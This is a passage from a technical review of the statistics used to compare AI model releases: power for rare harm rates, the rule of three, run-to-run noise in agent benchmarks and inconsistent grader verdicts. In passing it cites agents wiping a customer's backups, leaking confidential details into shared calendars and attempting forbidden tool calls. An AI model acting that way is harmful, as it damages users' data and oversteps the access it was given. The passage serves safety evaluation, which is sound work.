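In Kotawala's simulations, this test raised false alarms 3.5% and 4.3% of the time. It needed on average between 1.84 and 2.32 times as much data as a test with one look. On a knowledge benchmark with 12,032 questions, the required sample was 2.15 times as large. One pair of neighbouring models, 1.9 points apart, had an exact p-value of 0.00006 but did not pass the test. The 780-task comparison would require about 1,700 tasks at the same factor. That is a lot of extra testing for a developer who could simply agree to look five times. The method suits a public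 leaderboard better, because nobody controls when people look at the results.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes software that ends testing once the Bayesian interval is narrow enough, whatever the result, so it doesn't favor results that show a difference. In nine trial evaluations, the software cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. An error of 2.2 points may be acceptable for one model's score, but it is more than half of a 4-point change between releases. Intervals also narrow quickly when a rate is close to zero, which could end testing before a rare event occurs. To reduce this risk, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the measured rate is below 1%.

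Planned looks and Kotawala's bets both require each new observation to be independent. New tasks meet this condition, but repeat runs of the same 100 tasks do not if the claim is about the wider class of tasks.

### Halving a failure rate of 1%

For severe harms, even a rate of 1% would be high, and changes at that level are very hard to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated comparisons between a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and one that does so to 0.5%. Kaur generated 8,000 pairs of results for each of several public suites and counted how often a significance test detected the improvement.

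| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a halving from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The power figures come from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and would need about 3,680 prompts per version to reach 80% power. A two-sided test would need about 4,670, and its power would be about 11% on HarmBench and about 13% on AdvBench.

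At an assumed harm rate of 8%, four of the eight suites Kaur examined had enough prompts to detect a halving of that rate. The suites consist of prompts for chat models, and the simulation uses only their sizes. It assumes the harm rates and compares the two versions without pairing their results. XSTest's safe prompts measure whether models refuse too much, rather than harm.

Even when both versions run the same tasks, a suite of 100 agent tasks is too small to reliably detect a change in rare failures. If the old version is unsafe on 1% of tasks and the new one on half of those and no others, a sample of 100 tasks will contain on average 0.5 tasks on which the versions differ. The exact test needs at least six such tasks to find a significant difference, and a sample would contain that many in only about one in 80,000 comparisons. For 80% power, the developer would need about 1,600 tasks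 in this ideal case, and about 4,670 if the versions' failures overlapped only by chance.

Repeated runs can help, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. If every task carries the same 1% risk of failure, running each of the 100 tasks 47 times per version would provide the 4,670 runs required. If the agent always fails one task and never fails the other 99, repeating the tasks adds no information.

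The same suite is a little better at detecting a deterioration. If the failure rate starts at 1%, the suite has about 80% power to detect a rise to 9%, provided that no task improves. A rise to 3% would nearly always go undetected, even though the failure rate would have tripled.

### The rule of three

A suite too small to compare two rare failure rates can still put an upper limit on one of them. If a version is unsafe with probability p on each of n independent tasks, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper in a medical journal. With no failures in 100 tasks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is below about 3%. With no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the limit would be 0.57%.

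The limit on the failure rate depends on whether it covers only the tasks in the suite or the wider class they were sampled from. Suppose a version is safe in all ten runs on each of 100 tasks. For the suite alone, these count as 1,000 trials, and the average risk is below 0.3%. The limit for the wider class is still about 3%, because extra runs can't detect failures on tasks outside the suite. If 3% of the tasks in the class always cause a failure, there is about a 5% chance that the suite includes none of them. If the 100 tasks are close variants of 25 scenarios, the limit for the class could be as high as 11%.

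Showing that one failure rate is below a limit takes far less data than comparing two rates. A developer can show that a rate is below 1% with 299 trials without a failure, because a 1% rate would produce about three failures in that many trials and seeing none would be surprising. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 trials per version, because the developer has to distinguish about 47 failures from about 23 when both counts vary by chance.

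However, so few trials are likely to establish the bound only if the model is much safer than the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Its rate would have to be about 0.07% for it to have an 80% chance of doing so. If both versions are safe on all 100 tasks, their rates could still differ, with the old version's at 0.1% and the new one's at 2%, for example.

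A developer may therefore do better to set an absolute limit for severe harms and test the new version against it than to test whether their rate has changed.

### When one failure outweighs the average

Some safety researchers would go further and say that a 1-point improvement in the average seems irrelevant if an agent has wiped a customer's backups and does it again when the test is repeated. Kaur's calculation shows when a single failure is stronger evidence than a change in the average.

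The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is at some elevated level or at half that level. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For 100 independent trials, Kaur's formulas change the odds that the rate is elevated as follows:

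| Elevated rate | Halved rate | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | divided by 13 | divided by 6.5 |
| 1% | 0.5% | divided by 1.7 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | divided by 1.05 | multiplied by 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | divided by 1.005 | multiplied by 1.99 |

When the elevated failure rate is very low, a result with no failures is almost no evidence against it, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds that the model has it. The two results are equally strong evidence at an elevated rate of about 0.7% for 100 trials, or 0.13% for AdvBench's 520. Above that rate, a result with no failures is the stronger evidence. At 5%, even one failure in 100 trials is reassuring, because a model with that rate would fail about five times on average.

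One failure can at most double the odds that the higher rate is the true one, because the two rates here differ by a factor of two. It is worth taking seriously because it is also evidence that the agent is capable of the act at all. If graders and repeat tests would wrongly confirm such a failure 5% of the time, a confirmed failure multiplies the odds that the agent is capable of the act by 20. A result with no failures barely changes those odds, because an agent that is capable of the act but rarely does it would usually produce the same result. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 20 with the figures in the table, because they relate to different questions.

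For a severe harm, a developer mostly needs to know whether the agent can cause it at all. An agent that wipes backups once in 10,000 tasks will do so about 100 times in a million, and a reproduced failure shows the developer what to fix. But finding a failure in the new version does not show that it is worse than the old one, which may have the same fault. The result also depends on how hard the testers searched, since a determined attacker can make almost any model fail.

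In Kaur's example of deliberate attacks, if a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence either way. These figures are illustrative, and estimating the real success rates requires trying the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones.

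The developer can find out whether a failure is new by running both versions many times on the task that produced it. Ten runs would be too few, because an agent that fails on 10% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of getting through all ten without failing. Detecting a difference between 10% and 2% on that one task takes about 135 runs of each version. The run that first revealed the failure should not count towards the total, since the developer chose the task because of that run.

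## Experiments that repeat the same agent runs

The 100-task example assumed a run noise of 0.13 for the two versions together. Several research groups have measured run noise by running the same agent on the same tasks many times.

### Ten passes over 500 coding tasks

The largest of these experiments, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested coding rather than safety. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it has solved the problem. The experiment covered 12 configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Each configuration was run ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in total.

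Each configuration's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart across the ten passes, although nothing changed between passes. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. The gap between best and worst tends to widen as passes are added, so the standard deviation is a better measure of the variation. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent will be at least 2 points apart about a third of the time.

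The variance of a score over 500 tasks is the run noise of a single task divided by 500, so this figure gives a run noise of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11 per version. The 100-task example assumed 0.065. At 0.11, two passes by an unchanged agent would give different results on about 22 of every 100 tasks.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If one configuration's measured standard deviation is 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7. The median across 12 configurations is more reliable, and a developer with results for each task can get a still better estimate by averaging the tasks' variation across runs.

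Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any of the six model-scaffold pairs. Tiny rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, so two words with nearly equal scores can swap ranks. The setting did change some agents' performance. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0.

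### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differ, counting in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median first difference came at the 5th token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can affect all the later ones.

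One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. At temperature 0, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent guessed which file it needed, searched only there, and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code, and solved the task.

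The example shows how a trivial difference can decide an outcome. But early divergence can't explain why some tasks have unstable results and others don't, because nearly all pairs of runs diverge early and most still end with the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier because differences have more time to build up, which is plausible, but they did not test it by varying task length.

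### How many passes a comparison needs

From the standard deviation of the scores, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of passes that each agent needs:

passes = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / change)².

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this gives 9 passes per agent to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These numbers apply only to a suite of 500 tasks. With the same noise per task, a suite of 100 has a standard deviation √5 times as large, or 3.4 points, and needs five times as many passes:

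| True change (points) | Passes per agent, 500 tasks | Passes per agent, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 177 |
| 2 | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

Either way, detecting a 2-point change takes about 4,500 runs of each agent. A developer who read "9 runs" and ran each of 100 tasks 9 times would have an MDE of about 4.5 points, not 2.

The counts also apply only to the fixed suite, because all ten passes used the same tasks. If ω² were 0.03, as in the example, even unlimited passes over 500 tasks could not bring the MDE for the wider class below 2.2 points. Thirty-six passes can therefore establish a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but not on similar coding problems in general. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses 52 runs of each set-up on a single coding task. These runs can measure the noise on that task very precisely, but they can't show how much other tasks differ.

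### The share of variance that lies between tasks

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. GAIA has questions at three levels of difficulty that call for reasoning and tools such as web search. FRAMES has questions whose answers require facts from several documents, and they used 50 of its 824. They report the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from some questions being harder than others. The rest is run noise, whose size follows from their published figures:

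| Agent and questions | Success rate | Share of variance between questions | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 1 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o with search, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.089 |

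GPT-4o on level 3 has the lowest run noise in the table, because it almost always fails these questions and so there is little variance of any kind. Mustahsan and colleagues call its single-run results "essentially unreliable" because run noise makes up 70% of that variance. A safety suite on which the agent is rarely unsafe could likewise have a very low intraclass correlation and still give nearly the same unsafe rate on every pass. To compare two versions, the developer needs to know the absolute amount of run noise rather than its share of the variance.

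The same problem affects their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. On FRAMES, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o with search by 13.8 points, but the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.50. With 64 runs of each question, the standard error of that gain from run noise is only about 0.7 points, so the gain on these 50 questions is clearly real even though the correlation fell.

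They also recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for easier tasks and at least 32 for harder ones, because their estimates kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on level 1, the estimate fell from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. Most of this fall seems to come from their formula, which doesn't subtract the run noise left in each question's average score. Leaving that noise in would by itself give 0.64 with two runs, 0.60 with four and 0.58 with eight, compared with the 0.648, 0.614 and 0.587 they report. Subtracting it would give a rough estimate without this bias from a few runs per question.

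The balance between the two kinds of variance can be very different in other experiments. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, found more variance between repeated trials than between scenarios on all nine of its measures. For task completion, scenarios accounted for 27% to 31% of the variance. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran 432 configurations of a science agent five times on each of four tasks. They attribute about 54% of the variance in scores to run noise and the other 46% to differences between configurations, such as the amount of information in the prompt. These figures can't be compared directly with an intraclass correlation, which measures run noise against differences between tasks rather than configurations.

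### Repeated runs with safety outcomes

Studies of agent safety less often measure how much results vary between repeated runs. *AgentS4D* (2026) draws on 6,560 runs of 328 safety cases, but its margins of error reflect the choice of source tasks, not this variation. *SkillSafetyBench* repeated 60 cases three times, and 16 of its 30 risk categories had the same number of successful attacks in every pass. These matching counts are limited evidence of stability because each category averages only two cases, and the count stays the same if one case turns safe while another turns unsafe.

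The 110 tasks in *BARC-Bench* are ordinary office requests that an agent can carry out harmfully, for instance by putting the reason for a confidential performance meeting in a calendar that the whole company can read. Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe in all five attempts on 23.6% of the tasks and in at least one attempt on 46.4%, so its results were mixed on 25 tasks. The same calculation gives 47 tasks for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

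Such counts are enough to estimate run noise. A task that splits 4–1 over five runs has an estimated noise of 0.2, and one that splits 3–2 has an estimated noise of 0.3. Multiplying these values by the share of mixed tasks gives a range for the average noise across all tasks. With three runs, every mixed task splits 2–1 and has an estimated noise of exactly one third.

The same calculation works for other suites. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on 73 aircraft emergency tasks, in which success depends on acting safely. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. Bjarnason and colleagues report how often two of their coding agents would solve a task in at least one of five attempts, and how often they would solve it in all five.

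| Agent and suite | What counts as success | Tasks with mixed results | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, *BARC-Bench* | Safe conduct | 23% | 0.05–0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, *BARC-Bench* | Safe conduct | 43% | 0.09–0.13 |
| 12 models, *AeroCopilotBench* | Safe completion | 31% | 0.10 |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | Correct code | 27% | 0.05–0.08 |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | Correct code | 37% | 0.07–0.11 |
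| GLM-5.1, *AgentLens* | Correct code | 50% | 0.10–0.15 |

The safety results in this table are about as noisy as the coding results. The noise in the 100-task example, 0.065 per version, is near the low end of the range. Two passes by DeepSeek V4-Pro over *BARC-Bench* would disagree on roughly 17% to 26% of tasks, more than the two releases in the example did.

Results on other safety suites may vary less between runs, because of how *BARC-Bench* chose its tasks. *BARC-Bench* started from tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had acted unsafely in two of three runs, then used models to write variations on them. Choosing tasks that a model sometimes fails favours failure rates near 50%, where results vary most between runs. Even so, GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts at 72.7% of tasks, so at most 27.3% of tasks can have had mixed results.

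### Refusals across random seeds

*The Instability of Safety* tested models without tools. It ran each harmful prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label for its prompt 92.5% of the time. When the majority was taken from only the five replies at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All these figures slightly overstate agreement, because the single reply is itself counted in the majority.

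Errors on 7.5% of prompts add discordant pairs, but they change the total score by less than 7.5 points because errors in opposite directions cancel. The study's stability figures imply that two passes by Llama would give different labels on roughly 12% of prompts at temperature 1, compared with 2% or 3% at temperature 0. The share would be lower with only two labels, because some changes are between refusal and partial help.

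The majority label is also a poor ground truth for safety. If a model refuses a request in 12 of 20 runs and complies in the other 8, the majority label is "refusal", although users who ask will get help 40% of the time. An unsafe rate averaged over runs preserves that 40%.

Instability varied widely by topic. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. The same model could have very different run noise on a suite where half the prompts are copyright requests than on one with none, so a developer should be wary of using a noise estimate from a suite with a different mix of topics.

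### Three repeats of 84 prompts

*Mind the GAP* asked six models for data they should not retrieve, in six regulated fields such as finance and law, and counted any attempt to call a forbidden tool as unsafe. It estimated each unsafe rate from roughly 252 runs, three for each of 84 prompts. Its minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 percentage points assumes that all these runs are independent. If the three runs of each prompt always agreed, there would be only 84 independent observations, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 20 points.

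The paper acknowledges that the repeats are not independent and that its standard errors may be too small. As a check, it repeated the analysis 100 times, each time keeping one randomly chosen run of each prompt, and 13 of its 16 significant differences between system prompts remained significant every time.

Its test has a second fault, which acts in the opposite direction. It compares the conditions as if they had used different prompts, but the prompts were the same, and pairing them would have removed some of the variance. With three runs of each prompt, the two faults cancel if the prompts' underlying risks under the two conditions have a correlation of two thirds. If the correlation is higher, as it may well be for two successive releases, the test is too cautious. Averaging the runs of each prompt and then taking paired differences avoids both faults.

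The sample size matters most for the paper's finding that software blocking forbidden tool calls did not measurably reduce how often models attempted them. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 points. As noted in the paper, there may still be a deterrent effect too small for the experiment to detect.

### From 100 queries to 5,000

Instead of repeating old tasks, researchers can generate new ones, and in some fields software can do this almost without limit. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates network-management tasks and uses an emulator to check whether the agent solved the problem and whether its actions were safe. The paper compares five agents built on two models.

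With 100 queries about planning data-centre capacity, the confidence interval of the agent that eventually ranked first overlapped with those of two other agents by more than half, but the intervals no longer overlapped with 5,000 queries. In a second application, the task was to repair the rules that control traffic between parts of an online shop. Two agents looked about equally safe on 150 queries, but one was noticeably less safe on 2,000.

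The square-root rule predicts this. Fifty times as many independent queries make an interval about seven times narrower, so a margin of 9 points on either side shrinks to 1.3. Because the queries were new, the improvement applies to the wider class of queries as well as to the suite, but that class includes only queries the generator can produce.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude test. When two agents have equally wide intervals, an unpaired test can find a significant difference even if the intervals overlap by up to about 29% of their width. The agents whose intervals overlapped by more than half were therefore indistinguishable without pairing, though a paired test on the same queries could find a difference at still greater overlap. A developer who waits for intervals to separate completely will run more tasks than necessary.

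### When the grader changes its verdict

Some of the variation between runs may come from the grader. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language-model judges the same agent transcripts and safety policy three times at temperature 0. Two verdicts on the same transcript differed in 0.7% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. A larger model was not necessarily more consistent, since the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

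A grader that disagrees with itself creates discordant pairs even when the agents behaved identically. Suppose it changes its verdict between two readings with probability j, equally often in each direction and on every kind of transcript. If a perfectly consistent grader would find a discordance rate of d, this one will find

d + j × (1 − 2d).

The added term counts the matching pairs that the grader splits, minus the discordant pairs that it happens to make match. Grader noise also shrinks the measured change slightly, because some real differences disappear. For a true 4-point change and a discordance rate of 16%, the effect on the required number of tasks is as follows:

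| Judge | Verdicts that change on rereading | Discordant pairs per 100 tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent | 0% | 16.0 | 780 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 16.5 | 810 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 16.7 | 830 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 19.4 | 1,050 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 20.3 | 1,130 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 20.6 | 1,160 |

Using the least consistent judge means the comparison needs about half as many runs again. The judge's errors matter more when unsafe behaviour is rare. Under the same assumptions, it would wrongly mark about 3.5% of a perfectly safe agent's runs as unsafe, which could hide a real difference between unsafe rates of 1% and 0.5%.

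These rates may be too high for an ordinary suite, because graders are more likely to give inconsistent verdicts on ambiguous cases, and Weng and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which half the cases were ambiguous. In the larger of the two collections they drew transcripts from, human annotators had found about 10% of cases ambiguous.

The rate also depends on which model wrote the replies being judged. *The Instability of Safety* compared the labels that its judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave to pairs of replies that matched character for character. The labels differed for 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B. A new release that writes in a different style could therefore be harder to grade consistently than the old one.

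A steady total can hide a lot of disagreement between repeated judgments. *PASTABench* (2026) had seven models judge 1,139 fixed transcripts eight times each, and most of its scores had standard deviations below 1 point. But if a rate calculated over all 1,139 transcripts had a standard deviation of half a point, two passes by the same judge would disagree on about 6% of them. On a suite of 100 transcripts, that judge's score would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

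To separate the grader's noise from the agent's, a developer can have the grader read every transcript twice. If two passes by the old version disagree on 13% of tasks and the grader disagrees with itself on 6.8% of transcripts, the agent's behaviour accounts for disagreement on only about 7% of tasks. Grading each transcript three times and taking the majority would then reduce the noise with little extra compute, though it would help least on ambiguous cases. In other suites the grader has little effect on the results. *AgentLens* traced 60% of the variance in its overall score to whether the agent passed a formal check of its finished work, and *Mind the GAP* used fixed rules that always give the same verdict on the same tool calls.

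Repeating runs can't remove the effect of a change in the grader's instructions. Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy to the front without changing its meaning, and this changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond the changes expected from its usual inconsistency. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost all of those changes were from unsafe to safe. A developer who improves the grading instructions between releases has to grade the old model's transcripts again with the new instructions.

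### What carries over from coding to safety

A small difference should grow into a different outcome in much the same way in both fields, since a safety task is also a long series of steps in which each depends on the last. The amount of noise can be very different, because the unsafe rate limits it. If the average unsafe rate is p, run noise can't exceed p(1 − p), and it reaches that limit only when every task carries the same risk.

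*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations with simulated users, some of them attackers. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3. At 2%, run noise is at most 0.02, and two passes will disagree on no more than about 4% of tasks. At 58%, run noise can reach 0.24, and two passes could disagree on nearly half of tasks. The coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved between 16% and 64% of tasks, so their results had far more room for run noise than those of an agent that is nearly always safe or one that fails nearly every time.

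On a fixed suite of 100 tasks, detecting a fall in the unsafe rate from 2% to 1% takes at most about 24 passes by each version, compared with 177 for a 1-point change at the coding agents' higher noise level. The developer still has to detect a much smaller change than is usual in coding, because an unsafe rate that starts at 2% can't fall by more than 2 points.

Some safety tests have sources of noise that coding benchmarks lack. In the attacks that Asif and colleagues simulate, a second language model plays the user and writes each message in response to the agent's last reply. Two runs of the same task can therefore differ because the attacker sent different messages. Fixing those messages in advance would reduce the noise, but the agent would then face a weaker attacker.

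Runs that stop early also affect capability and safety scores differently. Wiedmann and colleagues gave their agents between 5 and 20 minutes. On an RNA structure prediction task, 72% of configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others. Mustahsan and colleagues count a run that times out as a wrong answer. In a safety suite, the grader may record such a run as safe because the agent never reached the dangerous step. A faster successor can then look less safe because it reaches that step more often, just as a more capable one can. Repeating the runs would only make that misleading difference look more certain, so the developer should report unfinished runs separately for each version.

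## Re-analysis of task-level results

In the 100-task example, the two versions disagreed on 16 tasks, and their results had a correlation of 0.46. Researchers can check how typical those figures are by using a test's published results for each question to compare pairs of real models.

### How much pairing saves

Kotawala compared paired and unpaired tests using five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four standard reasoning and arithmetic benchmarks, for a total of 40 comparisons. To detect a gap of the size observed, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − ρ), which implies correlations (ρ) of about 0.25 to 0.81, with a median near 0.53.

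Kotawala uses the unpaired formula from Miller's paper, which also gives a paired one. The factor of 2.15 therefore measures the loss from ignoring the pairing, not an improvement over Miller's own method.

Kotawala calls a gap between two models *resolved* if the test has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power. By this standard, 11 of the 40 gaps were unresolved: all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other in the top ten were unresolved.

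A gap counts as resolved only if it exceeds 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. For example, the models ranked eighth and ninth on MMLU-Pro split their discordant questions 787 to 684, for an exact p-value of 0.008, but Kotawala counts the gap between them as unresolved. The other three unresolved gaps on that test were not significant. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the measure adds nothing to the p-value. It is more useful for planning a test than for judging a finished one, but planning from an observed gap is unreliable, because if chance inflated the gap, the estimate of the required sample will be too small.

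### Close relatives on a leaderboard

The MMLU-Pro results include some models that are near relatives. The two at the top, calme-3.2 and calme-3.1, have consecutive version numbers. Kotawala's counts allow a comparison with less closely matched neighbours (the unpaired requirements follow from the models' scores):

| Neighbours | Gap (points) | Questions on which they disagree | ρ | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed, unpaired |
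|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2 and calme-3.1 | 1.2 | 3.0% | 0.92 | 1,700 | 22,500 |
| Homer-Qwen2.5 and ultiima | 0.9 | 4.9% | 0.90 | 4,600 | 44,700 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1.9 | 26.0% | 0.45 | 5,800 | 10,400 |

Pairing cuts the number of questions needed to distinguish the two calme models by a factor of 13. That comparison takes fewer than a third as many questions as the one between Reflection and Arcee-Blitz, even though the gap between the calme models is smaller.

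A 100-question suite would still be too small to detect a difference between the two calme models, even with their high agreement. They would disagree on about three questions, and the exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements. High agreement makes a small change easier to detect on a large test, but it also means that few tasks can have changed.

### When the gap lies in a few subjects

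MMLU-Pro draws its questions from 14 subjects, and a model may lead in law while trailing in physics. Kotawala therefore estimated how strongly the paired differences were correlated within subjects and adjusted the required number of questions by the design effect. The number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, the requirement rose from 433 to 13,621 questions because a few subjects accounted for much of the gap.

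That correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects. Someone who cares only about these 14 doesn't need it, and without it the 6.6-point gap is clear. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, grouping by difficulty left nine, and grouping at random left the original four.

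The correction was severe mainly because the groups were large. The within-subject correlation for the fourth and fifth models was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it produced a design effect of 31.5. On a suite of 100 tasks in 14 categories, the same correlation would give a design effect of 1.2. An agent-safety suite could have a much higher correlation within categories, for instance if the developer had just trained the new version against one type of attack.

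### Predicting the noise from the score

A developer planning a comparison doesn't yet know how often the two versions will disagree, but Wang found that the score alone predicts this fairly well. Wang used millions of question-level results to compare pairs of models with similar scores on many public tests that mark answers right or wrong. For models with accuracy p, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single model's result. The standard error of the gap between two models is therefore about the same as the standard error of either score.

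For an agent with an unsafe rate of 20%, the rule gives a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, the same as in the 100-task example, so the example is about as noisy as a typical capability test at that score.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model. Each question has its own probability u of a correct answer, which is the same for both models. Across questions, u follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, so the models nearly always get most questions right or nearly always get them wrong, and few questions lie in between. The rule follows in three steps:

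1. On a question with probability u, each model's answer has variance u(1 − u). The answers are independent, so their difference has variance 2u(1 − u).
2. The average of u is p, and its variance under this distribution is p(1 − p)/2. The average of u(1 − u) is therefore p − p² − p(1 − p)/2, which equals p(1 − p)/2.
3. Doubling this gives p(1 − p).

Since both models have the same probability on every question, ω² is zero and all the disagreement comes from run noise. Under this model, an unchanged agent with an unsafe rate of 20% would disagree with itself on 16% of tasks, the same rate as the two releases in the example. Real pairs of models differ on individual questions, but Wang found that total disagreement stayed close to the prediction even where those differences accounted for more of it.

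The model also implies that half of the variance in a single run comes from differences in question difficulty. In the 64-run agent experiments by Mustahsan and colleagues, that share ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The agents' run noise was therefore between about half and 1.4 times what the model predicts, which is close enough for a first plan, though a pilot is still needed.

Wang lists several exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models score little better than chance, the probability of success is similar on every question, and the models' results are nearly independent. Questions split less sharply into easy and hard for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, than for other models with the same score. One coding system produced outliers because it applied a fixed filter instead of generating a new answer.

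Guessing is the most worrying case for safety tests, and Wang did not test the rule on safety tests. If both versions of an agent have a 20% risk on every task, they will disagree on 32% of tasks, and the MDE on 100 tasks will be about 16 points instead of 11. A developer should therefore run the old version twice on the tasks and check the rule against the results before relying on it.

### How much of the noise repeats can remove

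Wang found that run noise usually exceeds the variation in true differences between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to run noise, so questions contributed under a fifth of the total variance. In Wang's example using the 164 coding problems in HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the gap needed for significance to between 2 and 4 points. The true gap would have to be roughly 3 to 6 points to be detected 80% of the time.

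One of Wang's comparisons resembles a comparison of successive releases. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model), and Wang evaluated both on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The standard error due to tasks was only about a sixth of that due to run noise, so ω² was about 1/36 of the run-noise variance. With one attempt per problem, the gap between the models was 1.7 standard errors, which left the difference in doubt. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors, enough to establish a difference.

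In other experiments, by contrast, most of the variance came from differences between tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* gave the same models the same correction requests in two formats, on 36 coding tasks with 13 repeats. Real differences between tasks made up 78% of the paired variance in the length of Claude Sonnet's answers, and 95% in whether another model, qwen3-coder, produced correct code. For qwen3-coder, the 468 pairs of runs, which the original plan had treated as independent, carried about as much information as 38 independent pairs, barely more than the number of tasks.

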